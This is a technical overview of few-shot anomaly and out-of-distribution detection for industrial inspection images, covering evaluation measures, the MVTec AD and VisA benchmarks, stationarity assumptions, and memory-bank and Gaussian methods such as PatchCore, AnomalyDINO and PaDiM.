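# Out-of-distribution detection for vision systems trained on few normal examples

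## The task, its measures and three kinds of stationarity

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution a system is meant to accept. When examples are scarce, a vision system has to learn what to accept from between one and a few dozen normal examples, which are images that someone has checked and found acceptable. It usually has no examples of what to reject. Factory inspection is the most common test case. Defective products are rare, nobody knows in advance what the next defect will look like, and a new product may need inspection from its first day on the line.

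Suppose a camera points straight down at glass bottles on a conveyor. An engineer photographs four good bottles, gives the images to the system and starts the line. From then on, the system must raise an alarm for some images but not others. This set-up is called 4-shot, because k-shot means k normal examples per product or class, and zero-shot means none.

### What counts as different

A bottle may arrive with a chip in its rim, a local defect that changes a small part of the image and leaves the rest looking normal. A jar, which is an object of an unknown class, may land on the belt. A technician may replace the lamp, making every later image differ from the first four even though the bottles are as good as before. The engineer wants an alarm for the chip and the jar but not for the new lamp. Changes in appearance that should not raise an alarm are called nuisance variation.

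The literature uses several terms for these problems inconsistently. *MVTec AD* (Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues, 2019) reserves "anomaly detection" for finding subtle deviations in small regions of images that otherwise closely resemble the training data. It uses "one-class classification" for judging whole images where the accepted and rejected kinds differ strongly, so that term would cover the jar but not the chip. Other papers use "one-class" to describe the training data. *PaDiM* (Defard, Setkov and colleagues, 2020) detects local defects but calls its setting one-class learning, because all its training images come from the normal class.

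"OOD detection" in its narrower sense developed around classifiers. A classifier should decline to label an image from outside its known classes, without losing accuracy on the known ones. This is the definition in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that tries to fit all these problems into one scheme. Models that link images to text have since changed the definition again. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the user types the names of the accepted classes, and an OOD input is one that belongs to none of them, regardless of what the model saw in training.

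Yang and colleagues base their scheme on two kinds of distribution shift, defined in terms of the image X and its label Y. Under covariate shift, the distribution P(X) changes while P(Y) stays the same; under semantic shift, both change. The jar is a semantic shift. The chipped bottle is still a bottle, so the survey treats it as a covariate shift and calls its detection "sensory" anomaly detection. Changes of style or domain are also covariate shifts, so the new lamp falls in the same category as the chip. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) instead treats a logical anomaly, such as a missing part, as a semantic shift and a change of lighting or camera position as a covariate shift.

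The answer in the lamp case depends on what the operator wants, so a formal definition alone cannot settle it. Yang and colleagues allow for this with a second definition, which counts an input as OOD if a model cannot or should not generalise to it. A factory wants its inspection system to keep working under a new lamp. For some medical uses, they note, a model should make predictions only for images that match its training distribution exactly. An unfamiliar imaging condition would then itself be a reason for an alarm. A system cannot infer which policy applies from four photographs taken under one lamp.

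### Encoders, patch features and scores

Four images are far too few to train a neural network from scratch, so most methods use an encoder, a network that turns an image into feature vectors. The encoder has already been trained on a large general dataset and usually stays frozen. Three kinds of encoder are common. ImageNet networks are trained to classify the objects in a large set of labelled photographs. DINOv2 is trained without labels, to predict another network's output for different views of the same image and to reconstruct patches. CLIP is trained on images paired with text, to bring each image's vector close to the vector of its own text.

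An encoder's training determines which differences show up in its features. Zou, Jeong and colleagues (2022) argue in *SPot-the-Difference Self-Supervised Pre-training for Anomaly Detection and Segmentation* that much label-free training is poorly suited to inspection. It trains a network to give similar features to two heavily altered versions of one photograph, which favours the overall subject over local details such as scratches. They add a second training goal that pushes apart the features of an image and a copy with a small patch blended in at a random place. The patch is cut from the same image and altered in colour. The same goal pulls together the features of an image and a copy with slight changes of colour or framing. In tests with plentiful images of both good and defective products, this improved the location of defects by 5.9% over one label-free encoder and by 6.8% over an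 ordinary ImageNet network, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to a defect. These tests used much more data than four good bottles would provide, but the concern about lost detail applies to any borrowed encoder.

A system needs more than one vector for the whole image to find a chip. *AnomalyDINO* (Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) presents a few-shot detector that uses DINOv2 for its strong patch-level features. The encoder divides an image x into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and returns one patch feature for each, giving a list f(x) = (p₁, …, pₙ). Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet produce a similar grid, and Defard and colleagues join the activations of three layers at each position into one vector.

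A detector then gives every patch an anomaly score, a number that is higher the less normal the patch looks. The score may be a distance to the features of the normal examples or a measure of misfit to a model of them. An image needs a single score, and a common choice is the mean of the highest patch scores:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} a_{(j)}(x)$$

Here a₍₁₎ is the highest patch score in the image, a₍₂₎ the second highest, and so on. Damm and colleagues average the top 1% of patches, whereas Defard and colleagues take the single highest score. The choice matters for small defects. With 1,369 patches, the top 1% is 14 patches, so a chip that covers one patch determines the maximum but has only a fourteenth of the weight in the mean. But four bottles don't cover all normal variation, so a harmless patch will sometimes score high because it has no good match. Averaging reduces the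 effect of such patches, which is the reason Damm and colleagues give for using it.

### How researchers measure detection

The system raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold t. Its false-alarm rate is the share of normal images that it flags:

$$\mathrm{FAR}(t) = P\big(s(X) > t \mid X \text{ normal}\big)$$

Most published results use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold t. The curve plots the share of anomalous images detected against the share of normal images flagged at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random anomalous image scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting half. A value of 50% is chance, and 96% means the defective bottle gets the higher score in 96 of 100 random pairs.

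AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new lamp added the same amount to every bottle's score, AUROC would not change, but a threshold from the previous week might now flag every bottle. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) studies this gap between ranking and alarms. Whether a few normal images are enough to set a threshold is a separate problem. AUROC also does not depend on how rare defects are. On a line with one defective bottle in a thousand, a false-alarm rate of 5% means rejecting about fifty good bottles for each defective one, however well the detector ranks them.

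For the location of defects the usual measure is AU-PRO. Bergmann, Batzner and colleagues (2021), in *The MVTec Anomaly Detection Dataset*, start from the per-region overlap. Let P be the set of pixels flagged at a given threshold, and let C₁, …, C_N be the separate defect regions that human annotators marked in the test images. Then

$$\mathrm{PRO} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{|P \cap C_k|}{|C_k|}$$

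Per-region overlap (PRO) counts every defective region equally, whatever its size. If a detector covers a stain of 10,000 pixels completely and misses a scratch of 100 pixels, it has found 99% of the defective pixels, but its PRO is 50%. AU-PRO is the area under the curve of PRO against the pixel-level false-positive rate up to some limit, divided by that limit so that the best possible value is 1.

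The false-positive limit strongly affects AU-PRO scores. In Bergmann and colleagues' benchmark, only 2.7% of test pixels belong to defects, and in their example a map with 30% false positives is useless. The best of the seven methods they compared scored 0.974 with no limit, 0.924 with a limit of 30%, 0.734 with 5% and 0.432 with 1%. AU-PRO scores are therefore comparable only at the same limit, which varies between papers. Defard and colleagues use 30%, while *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) uses 5% on MVTec AD 2, a dataset that shows each object under several lighting conditions.

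The same comparison supports using a pretrained encoder. At the 30% limit, the two methods with pretrained features scored 0.924 and 0.803, while three networks that learned from the product images alone scored 0.528 to 0.632. Those three had dozens to hundreds of good images per product, and there is little reason to expect them to match the pretrained methods when trained on only four.

A pixel-level false-positive rate also differs from a false-alarm rate. An image of 518 by 518 pixels has 268,324 pixels, so one false positive per image gives a pixel-level rate below 0.001%. If the production line stops whenever any pixel exceeds the threshold, that same error gives a false-alarm rate of 100%.

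### MVTec AD and VisA

Two public datasets are the standard inspection benchmarks. MVTec AD, from the German machine-vision company MVTec, has 5,354 images of fifteen products: five textures (carpet, grid, leather, tile and wood) and ten objects, including a bottle, a screw and a toothbrush. The training set has 3,629 defect-free images, from 60 of the toothbrush to 391 of the hazelnut. The test set has 467 defect-free and 1,258 defective images. Bergmann and colleagues made the defects by hand, in 73 types, and marked 1,888 defective regions. Each image shows a different specimen.

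VisA, collected by Zou and colleagues, is about twice as large, with 10,821 images (9,621 normal and 1,200 anomalous) of twelve types of object. Four types are circuit boards with many components, and four have several items in each image. The capsules and one of the two macaroni sets vary widely in position and pose, while the cashews, chewing gum and two fried snacks lie in roughly the same position each time.

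Few-shot studies use these datasets by giving the detector only k of the training images and testing it as usual. Detectors trained on the full sets have little room for improvement. Damm and colleagues cite an AUROC of 99.8% on MVTec AD and 98.9% on VisA. However, the test sets do not resemble production. About 73% of MVTec AD's test images are defective, and the AUROC does not show how often a detector would stop a production line that is running well.

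### Four images or 5,476 patches

Cutting images into patches seems to solve the shortage of data. Thai and Nguyen resize each image to 518 × 518 pixels, and DINOv2, which uses patches of 14 × 14 pixels, returns a 37 × 37 grid of 1,369 patch features. Four images of bottles give 5,476 features. Each feature has 384 components in their version of the encoder, so there are about fourteen features per component, which looks like enough to fit a simple statistical model.

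The 5,476 patches still come from only four photographs. All the patches from one photograph show the same bottle, in the same position and under the same lighting. The four bottles may also have come from one mould, in which case no number of patches from them would show what a bottle from another mould looks like.

A simple model from survey statistics shows the size of the effect. Take one component of the patch features and write its value for patch j of image i as

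$$z_{ij} = m + b_i + e_{ij}$$

where m is the overall average, bᵢ is a deviation that all patches of image i share, and eᵢⱼ is a deviation of the single patch, independent of all the others. Let ρ be the share of the total variance that comes from bᵢ. With k images of N patches each, the average of all kN values is as precise as the average of

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{kN}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent patches. For k = 4 and N = 1,369, the effective number is about 373 if ρ is 0.01, 40 if ρ is 0.1 and 8 if ρ is 0.5. These values of ρ are only illustrations; the true value depends on the product, the camera and the encoder. The formula also shows what helps. At ρ = 0.1, doubling the resolution in both directions quadruples the patches to 21,904 and lifts the effective number from 39.7 to 39.9. A photograph of a fifth bottle lifts it to 49.7. Even this is optimistic, since neighbouring patches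 resemble each other and their individual deviations are not really independent.

Artificial copies have the same limitation. Rotating each of the four images into eight orientations yields 43,808 patches but adds no new bottle. Rotation can still be useful because it builds in the engineer's knowledge that any orientation is acceptable. Damm and colleagues rotate their reference images for this reason, but warn that rotation does harm where a turned part is itself a defect. Thai and Nguyen apply the same counting rule to claims about products new to the detector, where more images or altered views of a known product do not add a product to the sample.

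### Three kinds of stationarity

Whether patches can substitute for images depends on what stays the same across patches or images. Let c be the circumstances of an image, namely its lighting and the product's pose and variant. Let P_u(z | c) be the distribution of the patch feature z at position u in normal images taken under circumstances c.

**Spatial stationarity**, also called homogeneity, means that normal patches follow the same distribution everywhere in an image:

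$$P_u(z \mid c) = P_v(z \mid c) \quad \text{for all positions } u, v$$

Plain leather under even light is nearly stationary across the image. The grain in one corner is representative of the grain in the middle, so even a single image contains many examples of what leather looks like. In practice, this often appears as self-similarity, meaning that a normal patch has many near-copies elsewhere in the same image. A bottle on a conveyor belt breaks the assumption because its rim, its base and the belt look nothing like each other. Leather also breaks it if a lamp at one side leaves half the image in shade.

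**Positional stationarity** means that a given position follows the same distribution in every normal image:

$$P_u(z \mid c) = P_u(z \mid c') \quad \text{for all normal circumstances } c, c'$$

A bottle that always stands in the centre of the picture satisfies this well enough. Position 700 shows the rim in every image, so a system can compare a new bottle's rim with those of the first four. A screw that lies at a random angle does not satisfy it. Without the condition on c, the screw would satisfy it too, because each position follows a single distribution across all angles. That distribution is so wide that thread, head and background would all count as normal at the same position.

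The papers disagree on how well the main benchmark, MVTec AD, meets this assumption. Defard and colleagues state that its objects are always centred and aligned in the same way. Bergmann and colleagues write that they placed metal nuts, screws and hazelnuts before the camera with a random rotation, and their account should carry more weight because they made the dataset. Defard and colleagues did recognise that real products are often misaligned, and built a second version of the dataset with random rotations of up to 10 degrees and random cropping.

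The assumption a method makes also determines its sample size. For leather, it can pool all 5,476 patches. For the centred bottle, a method that describes each position separately has four examples per position, too few to estimate how 384 components vary together without a further assumption. A method may instead pool the bottle's patches and accept at any position whatever appeared anywhere in the four images. This gives it more examples for comparison, but it may miss a normal piece of rim in the wrong place.

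**Deployment stationarity** concerns whole images and time. It means that normal images after deployment follow the same distribution as the normal examples:

$$P_{\text{set-up}}(x) = P_{\text{deployment}}(x)$$

Deployment stationarity plausibly holds for the bottle line in the hour after set-up, when the camera, lamp and batch of glass are the same. It also holds for the screws if they lie at random angles both before and after set-up. It no longer holds once the lamp is replaced. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* hypothesises that detectors that compare products with normal images from one lighting condition and camera position give good products higher anomaly scores when brightness or zoom changes. Results from two detectors supported this, as most good products under the strongest changes scored above the median for defective products in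 unaltered images. Deployment stationarity also matters for setting thresholds, where guarantees rest on the slightly weaker condition of exchangeability, meaning that calibration and test scores are equally likely in any order.

The standard benchmarks hardly test this assumption. In VisA's usual protocol, Zou and colleagues assign 90% of each object's normal images to training and the rest to testing, so both sets come from one collection with only slight differences in lighting. Bergmann and colleagues photographed MVTec AD under highly controlled illumination, although they deliberately varied it for some objects. A high AUROC on either dataset is therefore weak evidence that a detector will still work after the lighting changes.

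Methods differ in which of the three assumptions they need. Some avoid assuming deployment stationarity by taking their reference from images that arrive after deployment, but they must assume that most of those images are normal.

| Source of the description of normality | Spatial | Positional | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored patches from the normal images, pooled | In part: a patch may match one from any position | No | Yes |
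| A statistical model for each position | No | Yes | Yes |
| One statistical model for all patches | In part: all positions share one model | No | Yes |
| The rest of the test image | Yes | No | No |
| The other test images | In part, if patches may match across positions | No | No, but most test patches must be normal |
| Text alone, through a model such as CLIP | No | No | No set-up images to match, but the words must fit the product |
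| A few labelled images per class, one vector per image | No | No | Yes |

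## Comparing each patch with stored patches from the normal images

The most direct way to describe normality is to keep the patch features of the normal images and compare new patches with them. The stored features form a memory bank M. With d as a distance between features, the anomaly score of a patch with feature z is its distance to the nearest stored patch:

$$a(z) = \min_{m \in M} d(z, m)$$

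The argument for using this rule with very few images is that it does not estimate a distribution, so a normal patch needs only one good match in the bank rather than many examples of its kind. A photograph of a single bottle contains dozens of patches of rim, glass and belt. If the encoder gives similar features to all undamaged pieces of rim, the rim of the next bottle will have a close match. On this view, the difficulty of working with few images comes largely from poor features. A poor encoder scatters normal patches so widely that only hundreds of images can fill the gaps.

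### SPADE and PatchCore

Early nearest-neighbour detectors that used pretrained features compared whole images, so they could flag a chipped bottle but not show where the chip was. *Sub-Image Anomaly Detection with Deep Pyramid Correspondences* (Cohen and Hoshen, 2020) addressed this with SPADE, a method that needs almost no training. SPADE retrieves the normal images most similar to the test image, then searches their features for the best match to each position in the test image. The features come from several layers of a pretrained network, which describe the image at different resolutions.

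Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, replaced the search for similar images with a single bank of patch features for the whole product. Their method, PatchCore, has become the usual baseline. It takes its features from the middle layers of an ImageNet network because, according to the 2021 preprint, the deepest layers lose local detail and are biased towards classifying natural photographs, a task with little in common with inspection.

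PatchCore then pools each feature with its neighbours, typically in a 3 × 3 window. The pooled feature describes a slightly larger area and changes less when the product shifts a little, but the grid keeps its resolution. PatchCore also enlarges the coarser of two layers to the size of the finer one and joins their features, according to *AnomalousPatchCore* (2024), a later extension. A 224 × 224 pixel image gives 784 patch features.

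A product with 200 to 300 training images therefore has around 200,000 features, too many to search quickly. PatchCore keeps a subset C, called a coreset, chosen so that no original patch is far from a retained one. The ideal subset of a given size minimises the largest gap:

$$\max_{m \in M}\ \min_{c \in C} \lVert m - c \rVert$$

Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so PatchCore uses a greedy rule. It starts with one patch, adds the patch farthest from everything chosen so far, and repeats until the subset is full. This keeps rare normal patches that random sampling would probably miss. Four bottle images give only 3,136 features at this resolution, so compression hardly matters in the few-shot setting.

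At test time, PatchCore gives the image the score of its worst-matched patch. It can also adjust that score according to how isolated the matching stored patch is. Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma (2026), in *Mahalanobis PatchCore*, write out a version of this adjustment. Let z* be the worst-matched test patch, m* its nearest stored patch, and N the set of b stored patches nearest to m*, including m* itself. The score is multiplied by

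$$w = 1 - \frac{\exp d(z^*, m^*)}{\sum_{m \in N} \exp d(z^*, m)}$$

No term in the sum is smaller than the numerator, because m* is the nearest stored patch. The weight therefore lies between 1 − 1/b and 1. Ferrari and colleagues set b = 9, so the adjustment lowers a score by at most a ninth. The reduction is largest when all nine stored patches are about equally far from z*, as happens when m* belongs to a dense group. If m* is isolated, the score is almost unchanged. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) instead averages each patch's distances to its nine nearest stored patches, so that a single unrepresentative entry matters less.

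With full training sets, PatchCore reached an AUROC of up to 99.6% on MVTec AD. Roth and colleagues also tested it with few images and called the results competitive. Their supplement, *Towards Total Recall* (2022), reports consistently higher figures for PatchCore in this low-shot comparison, for both detection and location. A later test by WinCLIP's developers, whose detector also uses text, showed that the problem was still far from solved. Damm and colleagues report that PatchCore scored 83.4% in that test with one image per product and 88.8% with four. At that stage, a few images did not seem to hold enough normal patches.

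### A worked example

Suppose each feature has two components and the bank holds three features: A = (1, 1), B = (5, 1) and C = (1, 4). A test image has four patches, and their Euclidean distances to the stored features are as follows.

| Test patch | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| (5, 2) | 4.12 | 1 | 4.47 | 1 |
| (2, 4) | 3.16 | 4.24 | 1 | 1 |
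| (5, 7) | 7.21 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The image scores 5 if we take the maximum of its patch scores, and (5 + 1)/2 = 3 if we take the mean of the top half. A second image with patch scores of 0, 0, 4 and 4 scores 4 under both rules, so the maximum ranks the first image as more anomalous, while the mean ranks the second higher. The mean gives the right order if the first image shows a good bottle with one speck of dust and the second a bottle with a broad stain, but the maximum gives the right order if the first shows a tiny chip and the second a harmless reflection.

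In the same example, compressing the stored patches can raise a test patch's score even though the product has not changed. A greedy coreset of two patches that starts from A adds B, because B is farther from A than C is. C is then no longer stored, so the score of the test patch (2, 4) rises from 1 to 3.16. A missing reference image has the same effect if it was the only one to contain a patch like C.

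### AnomalyDINO

AnomalyDINO keeps the nearest-neighbour rule but changes the encoder and the steps around it.

1. Resize each normal image so that its shorter side is 448 or 672 pixels, and add rotated copies.
2. Pass these images through a frozen DINOv2 encoder and store all their patch features. The default encoder is the smallest version, with 21 million parameters, and there is no coreset.
3. Pass the test image through the same encoder. For products where masking works, discard the patches that show background.
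4. For each remaining patch, find the smallest cosine distance to a stored patch.
5. Average the highest 1% of these distances to get the image score.
6. To show where a defect lies, enlarge the grid of distances to the size of the image and smooth it.

Cosine distance compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$d(x, y) = 1 - \frac{\langle x, y \rangle}{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert y \rVert}$$

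For vectors of length one, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so both pick the same nearest neighbour.

The mask also comes from DINOv2. The method finds the direction along which an image's patch features vary most, the first principal component, and applies a threshold along it to separate object from background. This often fails on close-ups, where it can cut away part of the product. Damm and colleagues therefore check the mask on the first normal image, where the object should fill most of the centre. They turn masking off for products that fail this check and don't use it for textures. All twelve VisA products pass, but five of the ten MVTec AD objects fail, including the bottle.

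Masking the background helps because a few images rarely show all the dirt and marks that can appear there. In one image of VisA's capsules, the detector correctly classified the product as defective without the mask, but the high scores came from marks in the background. With the mask, the high scores came from the defect.

Rotated copies have a larger effect on some products, where they can help or hurt detection. With one normal image of a screw, they raised AUROC from 65.6% to 89.2%, because the test screws lie at many angles. On three of the four circuit boards in VisA, rotation lowered AUROC. Damm and colleagues attribute this to defects such as bent connectors, which can look like rotated copies of sound ones. They also show a misplaced transistor that the detector finds only without rotated copies. Even so, rotating the images of every product worked slightly better overall than rotating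 only those of products known to vary in angle.

The procedure is quick. On one data-centre graphics processor, building a bank from four images took 1.6 seconds, and scoring a test image took about 60 milliseconds.

### Results with one to sixteen images

The table gives image AUROC in per cent. The AnomalyDINO figures are for the higher resolution and average three runs with different normal images, except in the last row, which uses the full training sets without rotated copies. The SPADE and PatchCore figures come from the WinCLIP developers' test, which used at most four normal images.

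| Normal images | SPADE, MVTec AD | PatchCore, MVTec AD | AnomalyDINO, MVTec AD | SPADE, VisA | PatchCore, VisA | AnomalyDINO, VisA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 96.6 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 87.4 |
| 2 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 96.9 | 80.7 | 81.6 | 89.7 |
| 4 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 97.7 | 81.7 | 85.3 | 92.6 |
| 8 | – | – | 98.2 | – | – | 93.8 |
| 16 | – | – | 98.4 | – | – | 94.8 |
| All | – | – | 99.5 | – | – | 97.6 |

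On MVTec AD, AnomalyDINO with one image does better than PatchCore with four, and it comes within three points of its own result with the full training set. This is the best evidence for the view that the quality of the features matters more than the number of images. The number of images has even less effect on how accurately defects are located, with the PRO score rising only from 92.7% with one image to 95.0% with all of them.

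Counting errors makes the remaining gap look larger. With one image, AnomalyDINO puts 34 of 1,000 pairs of good and defective products from MVTec AD in the wrong order. Sixteen images reduce this to 16 pairs, and the full set to 5. More images help particularly on VisA, where one image gives 126 wrong pairs, sixteen give 52 and the full set gives 24.

The averages also hide large differences between products. One image is enough for an AUROC of 100% on carpet, leather and tile, where any part of the surface is representative of the rest. The second of VisA's two macaroni sets reaches only 62.2% with one image and 77.6% with sixteen. VisA's capsules also vary widely in position but reach 98.4% with one image, so loose placement alone does not explain the low macaroni results.

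Besides good features, text and training on another dataset can also make up for having few images. APRIL-GAN, which uses text and trains on MVTec AD first, scored 91.2% on VisA with one image. AnomalyDINO scored lower with one image, matched APRIL-GAN at four and overtook it at eight.

### How much of the gain comes from the features

PatchCore and AnomalyDINO differ by 13 points on MVTec AD with one normal image, but the encoder doesn't account for the whole gap. Damm and colleagues ran a fairer comparison between DINOv2 and vision transformers of the same sizes trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They turned off rotation and masking and used 224-pixel images throughout. DINOv2 was at least 4 points better on both datasets, which supports the claim that features matter, though the effect is smaller than the 13-point gap suggests.

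Masking and rotation together also added about 2 points on MVTec AD with one image. At the lower resolution, replacing the highest patch distance with the mean of the top 1% raised AUROC from 95.0% to 96.5% on MVTec AD and from 82.4% to 85.6% on VisA. This gain shrank as the bank grew, to 0.7 points on MVTec AD and 2.2 on VisA with sixteen images, as expected if averaging mainly keeps harmless patches that lack a match from raising the score. The separate gains may not add up to the full difference, because one change can alter the effect of another.

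Higher image resolution raised one-shot AUROC from 85.6% to 87.4% on VisA but changed it by only 0.1 points on MVTec AD. Damm and colleagues suggest that VisA's smaller defects and more complex scenes explain this gap. A larger encoder did not help consistently. The smallest DINOv2 model did best on MVTec AD, while larger ones did slightly better on VisA.

### What pooling all positions assumes

PatchCore and AnomalyDINO put patches from every position into one bank, so they do not need aligned images. However, they can miss a defect that looks like a normal patch from somewhere else. This can happen when the parts are all normal but their arrangement is wrong, because the bank does not record where each patch belongs or how many of each there should be.

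MVTec AD's cable has a defect of this kind. A normal cable contains three different wires, but in the "cable swap" images a second blue wire replaces one of them. Each patch of the extra blue wire matches a patch of the blue wire in the normal image. AnomalyDINO's AUROC for this defect is 50.2%, which is chance, compared with 92.7% over all cable defects with one normal image. More normal images would not help, since they would only add more patches of blue wire.

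A patch's features can include some information about its surroundings. Damm and colleagues describe DINOv2 features as combining local and global information, and PatchCore's pooling mixes in neighbouring positions. Two patches that look alike may therefore have different features if their surroundings differ. The cable result shows that this effect is too weak to rely on.

A bank can also misrepresent what is normal. If the engineer missed a chip in one of the four good bottles, the chip's patches enter the bank and similar chips will match them. Conversely, a different lamp or a texture at a new angle can make good patches unlike any in the bank.

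### Covariance-aware distances

Two methods from 2026 keep the bank but change how they compare a patch with it. Ferrari and colleagues start from the fact that Euclidean distance weights every direction in feature space equally. Suppose normal patches vary along two uncorrelated components, with a standard deviation of 4 along the first and 1 along the second. The patches (5, 1) and (1, 5) are both at distance 4 from the stored patch (1, 1). But (5, 1) differs from it by one standard deviation and (1, 5) by four, so (1, 5) is much stronger evidence of a defect.

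The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. Ferrari and colleagues first reduce each feature to fewer components, written R(z), that keep 99% of the variance. They then estimate one covariance matrix for all normal patches, stabilise it by shrinking it towards a multiple of the identity matrix, and factor the result as Σ = LLᵀ. With μ as the mean of the reduced features, each feature becomes

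$$z' = L^{-1}\big(R(z) - \mu\big)$$

Ordinary Euclidean search on the transformed features now gives the Mahalanobis distance:

$$\lVert z' - m' \rVert^2 = \big(R(z) - R(m)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(R(z) - R(m)\big)$$

The method is mainly meant to save memory, so it also builds the coreset in batches. On MVTec AD, it reached an AUROC of 0.989, compared with 0.979 for the same batch procedure with Euclidean distance. On the screw category alone, using the covariance raised AUROC from 0.836 to 0.937. The original PatchCore was slightly better overall, at 0.991, but its memory use peaked at 5.41 GB, compared with 2.78 GB for this method.

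These results are little guide to the few-shot case, because the smallest training set, for the toothbrush, had 60 images. Ferrari and colleagues varied the training set from 300 to 2,000 images of liquid-filled plastic ampoules, and the original PatchCore was more accurate at every size. With four images, this method may also be less reliable because it has to estimate a covariance, which the plain nearest-neighbour rule avoids.

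### Soft projection onto the bank

Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ProCon*, question the idea that one good match is enough. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a defective patch may happen to lie close to a single stored patch. They argue that a larger bank makes this more likely. Their method asks instead whether several nearby stored patches can jointly reproduce the test patch. It finds the five nearest stored patches m₁, …, m₅, gives each a weight that falls with distance, and measures what their weighted average leaves unexplained:

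$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z - m_j \rVert^2 / \tau)}{\sum_{t}\exp(-\lVert z - m_t \rVert^2 / \tau)}, \qquad r(z) = \Big\lVert z - \sum_j w_j m_j \Big\rVert$$

The scale τ is the median squared distance between the test image's patches and their nearest stored patches, so it adapts to each image and bank.

To see the difference, take the earlier bank with two neighbours instead of five, and an image with two patches, (3, 1) and (1, 5). The first patch lies halfway between A and B, so its nearest-neighbour score is 2. Soft projection weights A and B equally, which puts their average at (3, 1) and lowers the score to 0. The second patch is at distance 1 from C, on the far side from A, so its nearest-neighbour score is 1. Here τ is 4, the weighted average is about (1, 3.93), and the new score is 1.07. Soft projection therefore ranks the second patch as more anomalous, reversing the nearest-neighbour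 order. Soft projection could help when a few images leave wide gaps between normal patches, but it would also give a low score to a defect whose features fall in such a gap.

ProCon also builds five slightly different coresets for each of four encoder layers, takes the median score over the coresets and averages over the layers. In the paper's step-by-step comparison, which used 1% coresets, soft projection itself left image AUROC on MVTec AD unchanged at 99.7% and raised it on VisA from 98.2% to 98.5%. It improved defect localization more, raising AU-PRO by 1.1 points on MVTec AD and 2.5 on VisA. Using four layers raised image AUROC on VisA further, to 99.1%.

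Chae and colleagues used the full training sets, so the value of soft projection with a few images remains open. Their results do, however, help separate the effect of the number of patches from that of the number of images. MVTec AD has about 242 training images per product, and at their resolution a 1% coreset holds roughly 1,900 patches, about as many as two and a half images contain. Plain nearest-neighbour search on one such coreset reached an AUROC of 99.5%, while AnomalyDINO reached 96.9% with two whole images. The encoders and settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small bank can describe these products well if its patches come from hundreds of images, and that two images provide enough patches but too little variety.

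## Fitting a statistical model to a few normal images

A memory bank accepts only patches close to a stored one, so a bank built from two or four images misses some normal variation. A statistical model can capture part of what it misses. If the rims of four good bottles differ mainly in brightness, a model can treat brightness as a direction of normal variation and accept a fifth rim that is brighter than the other four. The nearest-neighbour rule would give that rim a high anomaly score. With so few examples, however, the model may infer the wrong directions of variation.

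A model also takes less storage than a feature bank, although this hardly matters with a few images. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) describes a detector whose fitted model usually takes less than 1 MB per product, whereas a bank built from all of a VisA product's training images holds about a million features. With one to four images, the detector scored an image's features in 74 milliseconds, close to AnomalyDINO's 80, so the case for using a model in the few-shot setting depends on its accuracy.

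### PaDiM

PaDiM, a method by Defard and colleagues, fits a separate Gaussian to the features at each position in the image. Each Gaussian has a mean and a covariance matrix, which records how much each feature component varies and which components vary together. Because PaDiM joins features from three network layers, the covariance also captures correlations between layers.

Huang, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Anomaly Detection via Category-Agnostic Registration Learning*, give the formulas for k normal images. Let f₁, …, f_k be the features at one position and μ their mean. The covariance and the anomaly score of a new feature f at that position are

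$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(f_i-\mu)(f_i-\mu)^{\top} + \varepsilon I, \qquad a(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the mean, here with a separate covariance for each position.

PaDiM fits a separate Gaussian at each image position, so it depends on the same part of the object appearing there in every image. If the bottles stand in different places, a single Gaussian has to cover the features of both the rim and the belt, and any features in between then also count as normal.

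PaDiM reaches an AUROC of 97.9% on MVTec AD with full training sets. Huang and colleagues tested it with a smaller network and measured 74.7% with two images, 78.0% with four and 80.5% with eight. PatchCore, which uses a memory bank, scored 85.8%, 88.8% and 91.3% in the same test. PaDiM loses far more accuracy than PatchCore when images are scarce, partly because of the mathematics of its covariance matrix.

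### What four images can determine

The deviations of k features from their mean add up to zero, so they span at most k − 1 directions. Without the term εI, the covariance matrix would have rank at most k − 1, and it would have no inverse if the features had k or more components. If each feature has 384 components, for example, four images show how features vary in three directions but not in the other 381.

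The term εI fills in the missing information by assuming a variance of ε in every unseen direction. Let λ₁, …, λ_{k−1} be the observed variances along the directions that the images span, t₁, …, t_{k−1} the deviations of a new feature along them, and r the part of its deviation that lies outside them. The squared score is then

$$a(f)^2 = \sum_{l=1}^{k-1}\frac{t_l^2}{\lambda_l+\varepsilon} + \frac{\lVert r\rVert^2}{\varepsilon}$$

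The choice of ε can change which of two patches looks more anomalous. For example, if two normal images have features (1, 0) and (3, 0) at some position, their mean is (2, 0), with a variance of 2 along the first component and 0 along the second. With ε = 0.01, new patches with features (5, 0) and (2, 0.5) score 2.1 and 5.0, so the second looks more anomalous. With ε = 1, they score 1.7 and 0.5, and the order reverses. The normal images provide no way to tell which value of ε is right, because their features do not vary along the second component.

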